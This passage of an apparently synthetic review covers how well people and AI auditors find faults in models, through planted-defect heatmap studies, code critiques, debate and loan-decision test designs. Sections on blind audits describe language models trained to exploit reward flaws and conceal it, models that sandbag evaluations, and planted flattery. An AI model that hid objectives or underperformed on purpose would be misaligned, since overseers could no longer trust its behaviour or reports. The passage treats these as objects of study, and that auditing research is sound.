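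The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of classifier. It fails for rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite, so analysts usually add half a rejection and half an acceptance to each group before working out the rates. If people give ratings instead of a yes or no, researchers can compute both rates at every cut-off and plot them as a curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty model gets a worse rating than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. This is true whether or not suspicion follows a normal curve.

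An inspector can find nearly every planted defect and still raise many false alarms. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an AI inspector in place of people. They trained 8 models to predict what happens to stroke patients, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, and had the language model GPT-6 Astra examine every model three times by querying it. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on the clean models, which would be a false-alarm rate of 88% if any listed problem counted as a rejection. Its lists were longer on average for the clean models (17.3 problems) than for the flawed ones (10.0).

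Liu and Yang checked 1,089 of the reported problems against the models, and 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Many of those were real but small irregularities, while 15% of all the checked reports described nothing the researchers could find in the model. A sound model in a debugging test therefore lacks only the planted defect. It can still have other flaws, so some false alarms may be fair complaints. The order of the problems in each list was more useful than the number of them, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it.

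Another way to deal with a general tendency to reject models is to make people choose between two. Ribeiro and colleagues took the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" and made a second version without many of the features that wouldn't carry over to other texts. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Online participants who saw explanations from both versions for up to six posts were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world.

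Distrusting everything gives participants no advantage in this design. But the study compared LIME only with a simpler method and had no group without explanations. The researchers had also cleaned the second version by hand, removing features that looked irrelevant to them, so the two sets of explanations differed in a way other people could easily recognise.

### Fifty-four quality testers

In the human part of their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to imagine they were quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The models sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds. For each model, participants saw dogs of four breeds with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated whether it was ready to sell to customers, from 1 ("definitely not")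 to 5 ("definitely"). Participants gave a reason by picking one of four ready-made answers or using their own words.

The heatmaps came from three gradient methods. Gradient shows the gradients themselves, SmoothGrad averages them over many noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the spurious one, which had learned to associate each breed with a background (beagles with a canyon, for instance). With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. The model trained on random labels got medians of 1 or 2 with every method. Participants also rejected a model whose last layer had been reset and a model shown breeds it had never seen.

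The mean ratings give a clearer picture of the spurious model:

| Heatmap | Sound model | Spurious model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

Participants told the two models apart with the first two methods but not with the third. The study can't show whether the heatmaps were responsible, because every participant saw some kind of heatmap. The photographs shown for the spurious model also had the planted backgrounds, so an attentive participant might have become suspicious without looking at a heatmap.

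Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the model's predictions to decide that it was defective. The participants' reasons support this for three of the four defects. They rejected the mislabelled model, the reset model and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds overwhelmingly because the predicted labels were wrong. But those defects are visible in the outputs, so people had little need of a heatmap. For the spurious model, a majority of the participants shown each method's heatmaps said that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Some of them recommended the model anyway, so noticing an odd heatmap evidently does not always lead people to reject a model.

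The result may also depend on how familiar people are with dogs. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the labels in a task where they have no expertise, because they couldn't tell which labels were wrong.

Reasons chosen from a list are easy to count, but they don't establish that someone has found the defect. "It didn't highlight what I expected" could describe any strange heatmap. Written answers show more, and the evaluators who read them shouldn't know which group each answer came from. If 75 inspectors reject a faulty loan classifier but only 40 mention the district or the postcode, the other 35 reached the right verdict without finding the defect and may not be able to help fix it.

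### Knowing what to look for

A company's engineers may have no idea what is wrong with a model, while an auditor may already suspect a particular defect. Adebayo and colleagues addressed this difference in a 2022 study. They planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. A hospital tag and a pattern of stripes were easy to see, and the third signal was a slight blur in the background.

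Before involving people, they compared the heatmaps from faulty and sound models in three ways:

- The known-signal measure takes images that contain the signal and compares the faulty model's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- The unknown-signal measure takes images without the signal and compares the heatmaps of the faulty and sound models. A high score is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would alert someone who had only ordinary images to look at.
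- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images that do contain the signal. A high score is bad here too, because the sound model then appears to rely on the signal as much as the faulty one does.

These are the similarity scores for the hand X-rays:

| | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
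| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods mark the tag fairly well when the image contains it, but none marks the blur. Guided Backpropagation looks best on the known tag but has the worst score for false alarms. This fits the 2020 finding that its heatmaps depend only weakly on the model.

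The scores for the unknown tag only partly support the paper's conclusion that the methods don't reveal a signal nobody knows about. By the paper's rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so three of the four methods drew noticeably different heatmaps for the two models. This difference wouldn't help most inspectors much, though, because they usually have only one model. Even with two, they would still have to work out which was faulty and why.

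A heatmap that marks the planted signal in a model without the defect can be accurate. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a speech emotion classifier trained on recordings with planted coughs. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a classifier trained on the clean recordings, the explanation still gave the cough some weight. That may be accurate, since a model that seldom encountered coughs in training could well react to one. If so, an inspector who rejected the clean classifier for this reason would raise a false alarm even though the explanation was correct.

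In the human part of the 2022 study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on the same scale from 1 to 5. Adebayo and colleagues randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. They tested three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad; TCAV, which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that someone defines with example images; and influence functions, which pick out the training examples that affected an output most. Unlike in 2020, they also included a control condition that showed only the model's predictions.

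The median ratings were:

| | Not told: sound | Not told: faulty | Told: sound | Told: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants were not told what to look for, their median rating of the faulty model stayed at or above the middle of the scale with every explanation method. When they were told, it fell below the middle only with TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the signal is unknown, and that only TCAV is effective when the signal is known and visible.

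In the group that wasn't told, all three explanations significantly lowered ratings of the faulty model compared with predictions alone. Influence functions also lowered the median rating of the sound model, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general. SmoothGrad and TCAV left that median at 4, one point above the faulty model's, whereas the two medians were equal with predictions alone. These two explanations look like they helped people tell the models apart slightly better, but not enough to make them reject the faulty one.

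The evidence for that gain is weak. The paper also reports that people's ratings of the sound model differed significantly from the control, so the ratings must have changed even though the medians are equal. Whole-number medians are also too coarse for calculating d′, which requires the share of people who rejected each model.

In the group that was warned, the faulty model's rating fell to 2 with TCAV, but the two models' ratings still differed by one point. The warning may have made people more critical, since the median rating for the sound model with predictions alone was 3 among people who were warned and 4 among those who weren't. A study that warns its participants should therefore warn the control group in the same words, as this one did.

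Researchers can also reveal the signal without mentioning it, through the examples they choose to show. According to Adebayo and colleagues, someone who wants to confirm that a model relies on a tag has to look at heatmaps for images that contain the tag, and for the class associated with it. If every image in a study has a tag, the inspector doesn't have to work out which images to check. Showing only refusals from the marked-down district would have the same effect for the loan classifier.

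### Do planted defects resemble natural ones?

COCO, a large public collection of photographs, contains many spurious correlations that nobody planted. Plumb and colleagues found that a classifier trained on it detected 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was in the picture, but only 41.2% when no one was. When they hid the people in photographs that contained both, the classifier's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time. They repeated this for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 where hiding one object changed the prediction about the other at least 40% of the time.

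These faults differ from the planted ones in several ways. One classifier had many of them at once, and its reliance on each was often partial, whereas the 2022 study counts a model as spurious only if adding the signal changes more than 85% of the relevant outputs. (The comparison is rough, because the natural faults were measured by removing an object and the planted ones by adding a signal.) Some natural faults worked in the opposite direction. For example, a cat in the picture made the classifier less likely to report a tie. Others had no obvious source in the training data. Hiding people affected the detection of toothbrushes, though people were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest.

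A single, strong, visible planted defect is probably easier to find than most natural faults, so a method that misses it is unlikely to do much better in practice. Finding it is weaker evidence that the method will find natural faults. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise for finding spurious features mostly when those features are simple. But natural faults can be easier to guess than planted ones. An experienced developer might guess that a racket detector relies on people, but nobody would have reason to expect a planted link between beagles and canyons.

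Partial reliance also affects how many examples people need to see. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, show that a conclusion drawn from one example can generalise badly. In one review, a sentiment classifier gave the word "memorable" a SHAP score of 0.48. Someone might infer that more positive words score at least as high, but this was true only 3.1% of the time. Four photographs may be enough to expose a classifier that always relies on the background, but could easily be too few to expose one that does so occasionally. One odd case among them could also make a sound classifier look faulty.

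The choice of examples matters as well as the number. When Ribeiro and colleagues had people choose between two classifiers, participants did much better with posts an algorithm had picked to cover many important words than with random posts.

Even an expert may not be able to identify a fault that nobody planted just by looking at an explanation. Plumb and colleagues present a heatmap that seems to show a classifier ignoring the person in a photograph of a tennis player. But when they removed the person, the classifier no longer detected the racket.

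People may also disagree about whether a behaviour is a defect. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that unusual behaviour in a medical model can be rare but clinically valid, so medical experts often have to decide whether it is a fault. The main reason for planting a defect is to avoid this dispute.

Recent studies with practitioners use more realistic faults but lack experimental controls. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP had two known faults: words written in an image could override what the image showed, and swapping a man for a woman shifted the output towards lower-status jobs. Participants first saw which internal components had contributed to an output, and could then strengthen or weaken those components and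 watch the output change.

Seven of the eight participants recognised the first fault and all eight recognised the second. All eight also corrected the outputs, including one who fixed the first fault in four attempts without identifying it. These results don't show that the explanations helped, because the study had no group without explanations and no model without a fault. The correct label also appeared beside every image, and both faults were visible in the images. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the faults were easy to spot, and one participant asked for a problem that they couldn't have solved on their own.

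*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had computer science graduate students mark which of a model's concepts were spurious, in six debugging sessions. The task is close to what a developer would do when repairing a model. The students knew from the start that they were looking for spurious concepts, like the told group in the 2022 study.

Researchers could study a natural fault and still have a proper control by repairing a faulty model and using the repaired version as the control. Plumb and colleagues trained a classifier to tell runways from streets, and removing the aeroplanes from runway photographs changed its output 50.7% of the time. After they retrained it on edited photographs, the gap in accuracy between runways with and without aeroplanes shrank by 82%. Inspectors could judge the original and repaired classifiers, with and without explanations,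 and the researchers would know which one relied more on aeroplanes. They would still have to measure how much the repaired classifier relied on aeroplanes, because the repair did not close the gap completely.

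## Tests of catching wrong answers and hidden behaviour

In a planted-defect test, people usually judge a whole model. In other debugging tests, they can look for narrower or vaguer targets: one wrong output, a kind of input on which the model often fails, or a behaviour that researchers have trained into a language model. People often describe their findings in their own words, so someone has to decide which descriptions are right.

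### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. They gave the workers the correct label for each photograph, told them that an algorithm had got it wrong, and asked which of five labels the algorithm had output. They drew the other four options at random from a set of 1,000 labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps, made with three different methods.

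Workers did worse with the heatmaps in both experiments. In the first, they picked the right label 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without, but the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs for two separate groups of workers. The researchers also sorted the classifier's errors by their probable cause:

| Probable cause of the error | Photographs | With heatmaps | Without |
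|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Classifier labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The two objects look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Classifier relied on the background or setting | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |
| All | 200 | 63% | 73% |

The losses were statistically significant only overall and for lookalikes and backgrounds. Random guessing would score 20%, so people did well without any explanation. They could often find the right answer by choosing the label that best matched the photograph, since the other options were random. That strategy should work best for lookalikes, and the heatmaps may have drawn people away from it. Shen and Huang suggest other possible reasons for the losses, such as heatmaps that represent the classifier poorly, but the experiments can't show which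 reasons are correct.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. In the second experiment, 42 workers saw heatmaps and 63 didn't, and each group gave 1,000 answers. The statistical test compared photographs, so it didn't allow for the chance that one group contained more careless workers.

Everyone knew that the classifier was wrong about every photograph, so this was an imitation test restricted to mistakes. A test of whether explanations help people notice mistakes needs both right and wrong outputs.

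### Help from written critiques

With a long output, such as a summary or a program, people have to find the flaw as well as judge that there is one. Several studies have given people critiques, which are a language model's comments on what is wrong with an output. Critiques don't account for why the model produced the output, so they aren't explanations in the sense used here. But the same study design would work for self-explanations, and these studies measured how many false flaws people report, which heatmap studies often leave out.

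In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in text summaries. Some participants also saw eight critiques written by a model. In one set of summaries, the writers had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect and recorded what it was. Participants found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

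The writers also judged whether the other reported flaws were real. They accepted 71% of the reports made with critiques and 73% of those made without, so the critiques seem to have done little harm to accuracy. But people reported more flaws with critiques, averaging 0.96 valid reports per summary compared with 0.62 without. These figures imply about 0.39 invalid reports per summary with critiques and 0.23 without, an increase of roughly two-thirds.

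*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test at OpenAI with computer code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. Other contractors reviewed the programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. In assisted reviews, the form already contained comments from CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. Raters then compared reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

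Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors. On a separate set of bugs that people had already noticed in ChatGPT's work, contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone. Their reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those of contractors alone, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews. The contractors evidently deleted some of CriticGPT's false comments and left others in.

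These catch rates don't apply to ordinary code. The bugs were unusually hard to catch because the contractors who inserted them were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. Both studies also used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence about how to run such a test than about how much a critic helps now.

A critic that misses most flaws may not help. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from a ChatGPT review found no more of the injected issues than reviewers who worked alone. ChatGPT's reviews missed more than half of those issues on average. Another group started from a review that listed every injected issue, and these reviewers usually kept all of the issues. This suggests that the automated reviews weren't good enough, rather than that people were unwilling to use them. A study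 can easily check this by giving one group a perfect critique.

More recent studies have tried debate, in which two AI agents argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after advice from a single AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical evidence that this rise was more than chance.

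Other forms of help have done less well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from an already accurate model. Neither study found an overall advantage from the help, even when participants could search the internet.

A visibly flawed explanation can also expose a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies. This result may not hold for a model whose explanations for wrong answers are more consistent.

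### Teaching people where a model fails

Checking every output is slow. If a model's mistakes follow a pattern, people could learn the pattern once and be careful with the cases that fit it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

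error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct outputs that fit it

Suppose the loan classifier makes 100 mistakes, 40 of them in the marked-down district, where it also gets 60 applications right. The pattern "applicants from this district" has a coverage of 0.40 and an error ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. Stringham and colleagues consider a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning at least one error in every three cases. They note that a hospital might want to warn people at a much lower ratio. A pattern such as "difficult applications" might cover most of the errors but be too vague to apply.

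Mozannar and colleagues had earlier taught people the failure patterns of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, on multiple-choice exam questions, but found no improvement in how accurately people answered with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to the measure, because someone can know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. They therefore asked participants only whether they would use the AI.

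Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, chose "use AI", "don't use AI" or "uncertain" for each of 20 questions. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and repeated the 20 questions. The researchers had first tried online workers, but after running a pilot and rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses.

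Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (0.88 standard deviations). The results varied greatly by subject:

| Subject of the question | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| No taught pattern applies | 0% | 63% |
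| Computer science (high school) | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Statistics (high school) | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Accuracy fell in four subjects, none of which the descriptions mentioned. People seem to have applied the descriptions to them anyway. For example, they had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and may have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the teaching, but on only 3 afterwards. A pattern that holds for the questions it came from can therefore make people worse at judging questions that merely resemble them.

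The overall gain is hard to interpret because everyone answered the same questions twice, and no group did so without the teaching. The questions that fit no taught pattern are a bigger problem. To get these right, participants had to recognise that no description applied, which they could hardly do before seeing any. If 5 of the 20 questions were of this kind, the rise in scores on them from 0% to 63% would add about 16 points to the average score. The average gain was 20 points for people without a graduate background in computer science and 11 for the rest, so these questions could account for much of the gain. The gains on global facts and elementary mathematics are better evidence that people learned something about the model.

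### Blind audits by human teams

A language model can also have a behaviour that appears only in certain situations and that it denies when asked. Researchers train such behaviours into models and then have auditors look for them. The audit is blind if the auditors don't know what the behaviour is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to hide this. Four teams with different access to the model looked for the hidden objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send the model messages, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

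This shows that people can find a concealed objective of this kind without a hint, but four teams are too few to estimate precisely how often they would. If the teams are treated as a random sample, three successes in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The evidence that access helped is suggestive but weak. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also had several sources of information at once, so their success doesn't measure what any particular explanation method added.

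The audit also had no harmless model for comparison, so a team could have suspected every model without penalty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on a test than they could, and three didn't but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to tell them apart and state how confident they were about each.

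Under rules set in advance, the auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to every harmless one. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had judged one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, they got two of the five right.

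Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. They also point out that the apparent success of some methods after the answers were known is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

### AI auditors in place of people

Human teams are hard to recruit and can't audit the same model again once they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues used one, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, to compare auditing tools on 56 models, which between them had 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the behaviour.

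The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity generally did less well, but some helped with particular behaviours. For example, the auditor discovered that one model was biased against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. In other cases the tool displayed relevant evidence but the auditor didn't follow it up, much as people often fail to use a correct highlight.

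The sample is smaller than it looks because sixteen attempts by the same AI are not independent, and the 56 models share 14 behaviours and one original model. The rule for success is also generous. If each guess had a 10% chance of matching by luck, independently of the others, ten guesses would include a match 65% of the time. The real chance may be much lower, and auditing models with no planted behaviour would help measure it.

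*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) included a model with no planted behaviour, and the auditor could answer that there was nothing to find. The auditor rarely gave that answer when the instructions forbade the model to deny having goals, so the false-alarm rate depended on how the researchers had set up the conversation.

Success also depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The tools still varied widely in how well they revealed it, and often did worst when the researchers had blended the behaviour into the model's normal training. In *How to train your model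 organism* (2026), AI auditors examined 163 models with planted biases and succeeded more often with models that expressed the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). The results of such audits may therefore depend as much on how often the model expresses the bias as on how good the tools are.

Tools that do well on planted behaviours may also fail on natural ones. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools of kinds that had helped in earlier audits. None helped AI predictors foresee how changing a prompt would affect naturally occurring behaviour.

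A study without human participants can't measure whether people would understand a tool's output, believe it, or have the patience to read it. An AI auditor might be able to use a list of thousands of internal features that would overwhelm most people, but it might also miss something that any customer would find strange. AI judges don't consistently do better or worse than people, either. In the study of COVID-19 claims, AI judges who saw a debate were right 78.5% of the time and people 70.1%. In the study of scientific discoveries, people corrected themselves after a debate, but weaker AI judges did not.

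People are also needed to decide what counts as a fault, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked for it and what they will do with it, as Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. In their study, 71 people tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. AI help raised the share of successful attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change, so including people in a study doesn't guarantee that the judgements are their own.

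### Scoring open-ended findings

When people can report anything, the score depends on rules that researchers should fix before they see any reports. For the loan classifier, the procedure could be:

1. List the true defects and write down what a report must mention to count as finding each one. Check every defect against the classifier.
2. Include a sound classifier, and tell inspectors that some classifiers may have no serious fault.
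3. Give everyone the same time, including the time they spend reading explanations, and limit them to a fixed number of findings ranked by importance.
4. Remove any sign of which group a report came from. Have two graders match each finding to the list independently, and a third person settle disagreements.
5. Test the findings that aren't on the list, and sort them into real faults, trivial complaints and false reports.
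6. Publish the number of false reports alongside the number of defects found.

An incomplete or faulty answer key can ruin the results. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated a study in which AI reviewers judged whether programs were correct. With the original scoring, reviewers who also had to explain and fix each program rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. Most of these apparent false alarms came from errors in the answer key. The code meant to verify one set of programs had never run its tests, and 79 programs that passed a first check of the labels later turned out to have defects. With corrected labels, the reviewers rejected 5.9% of the correct programs when they had to explain and fix, and 3.7% when they gave only a verdict.

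A written description of each defect also helps graders. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more when they could see one for a known bug. Graders also need a rule for partial matches, since "unfair to some applicants" is true of the postcode fault but wouldn't help anyone repair it. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the auditor examined models trained on answers from other models that had planted behaviours. Its description was at least partly right 78% of the time when it was given three answers, but exactly right only 49% of the time even when it was given 50.

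Suppose that two groups of 20 inspectors examine a loan classifier with three listed defects. Each inspector can report up to five findings, so each group has 60 chances to find a listed defect. These results are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 50 | 80 |
| Listed defects found | 18 (30%) | 27 (45%) |
| Other real faults | 6 | 9 |
| False or trivial reports | 26 | 44 |
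| Inspectors who ranked a listed defect first | 11 | 12 |

Inspectors with explanations find 50% more listed defects than inspectors without them, and the share of their findings that are real is only slightly lower (45% against 48%). They also submit 18 more false or trivial reports. If each finding takes an hour to check, the bank needs 30 extra hours to confirm 12 extra real defects. The first-ranked findings are almost equally good in both groups, so a bank with time to check only one finding per inspector would gain very little from the explanations.

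To estimate how many matches are luck, graders should compare the reports on the sound classifier with the same list of defects, without knowing which classifier they describe. If they match 10% of those reports to a defect that the sound classifier doesn't have, then roughly 5 of the 18 matches without explanations and 8 of the 27 with them may be luck. The gain from explanations would then shrink from nine listed defects to about six.

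## Setting up a joint-task test

In a joint-task test, researchers count how often loan officers make the right decision with different kinds of help from the AI. Noticing that the classifier is faulty improves an officer's score only if it leads to a better decision about the applicant.

### The conditions and what each comparison measures

Each condition gives people different information about the same cases. For the loan classifier, a full set could look like this:

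| Condition | What the officer sees with the application | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Nothing more | AI alone | Who does better without help |
| AI alone | No officer takes part | Each team | Whether adding a person improves on the AI |
| Prediction only | "Refuse" | Person alone | The effect of the AI's answer |
| Prediction with confidence | "Refuse, 0.91" | Prediction only | The effect of the confidence |
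| Prediction with explanation | "Refuse, 0.91" and a list of the features that counted most | Prediction with confidence | The effect of the explanation |
| Explanation without prediction | The list alone | Person alone | Whether the explanation helps people read the application |
| Placebo explanation | "Refuse, 0.91" and a list of features picked at random | Prediction with explanation | The effect of the explanation's content |

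The AI-alone condition needs no participants, because researchers can score the classifier's outputs on the same files. If a study has room for only two groups, one should see the prediction with its confidence and the other should see the explanation as well. If the first group saw only a prediction such as "refuse", the explanation might appear useful even if it helped no more than a confidence score would.

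When researchers show an explanation without the model's prediction, a list that reads "postcode −0.42" reveals the output, so they have to remove the signs and show only which features mattered.

Anything else that people can consult must also be the same in every group. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with an AI's help. Some saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, others saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a control group saw only a number for the uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they saw an explanation. If an explanation quotes a document that the control group can't read, the study also measures the document's effect.

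Tests with language models can include further conditions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared five conditions: the answer alone, and the answer with either the model's full step-by-step reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

### Deceptive hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan tried most of these conditions on one task. Participants read reviews of Chicago hotels and judged whether each was genuine or deceptive. The data contained 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 deceptive ones written by paid online workers. A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly.

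Each condition had 80 participants, who practised on three reviews, passed an attention check and then judged 20 more. They earned five cents per review and two cents extra for each right answer.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and AI's label | 61.9% |
| The same, with two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The same as the label condition, with a heatmap | 72.5% |
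| The same as the label condition, with a statement that the AI is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87.0% |

The two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, came from the training data. The heatmap used blue shading for the ten words with the largest weights, but didn't show which label each word supported.

Participants with no help did about as well as guessing. Explanations without the label helped only slightly, and the gain was statistically significant for highlighted words but not for similar reviews. Even the gain from highlighted words may have depended on the practice. One practice review was deceptive and had many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant described looking for the same pattern later. Without the practice, participants couldn't have told from the blue highlighting which label "my" supported.

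When people could see the label, the heatmap added 10.6 percentage points, and a sentence about the AI's accuracy, with no explanation, added 12.7. No group saw a confidence score for individual reviews, so the study can't show whether the heatmap would have added anything beyond that score.

Lai and Tan falsely told other participants that the AI was only 50% accurate, and these people still followed it more often than those told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this difference. If a study tells participants how accurate the AI is, it should therefore tell every group in the same words.

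### What random highlights reveal

Lai and Tan also included a placebo, which showed the AI's label and highlighted the same number of words at random. People followed the label on 73.4% of reviews with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Both rates were significantly higher than the rate with the label alone.

Guo and colleagues later used the data to estimate how much each display raised accuracy:

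| Added to the AI's label | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The real heatmap produced a gain of 10 points, but the placebo, random highlights that carry no information about the classifier, produced a gain of 7. The content of the real heatmap therefore accounts for only about 3 points, and even that figure is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Without the placebo, a reader could easily attribute all 10 points to the information in the heatmap.

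Meaningless highlights can raise accuracy because the AI was far better at this task than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more often helped them. Suppose someone follows the label on a share t of the reviews, regardless of whether it is right. That person is correct when following a right label or rejecting a wrong one, so

accuracy = 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

For the real heatmap, t was 0.787, which gives 71.2%, close to the measured 72.5%. For the random heatmap, t was 0.734, which gives 67.3%. The formula predicts an advantage of about 4 points for the real heatmap, slightly more than the 3 points in the reanalysis. The real heatmap may have been more persuasive without helping anyone recognise a wrong label.

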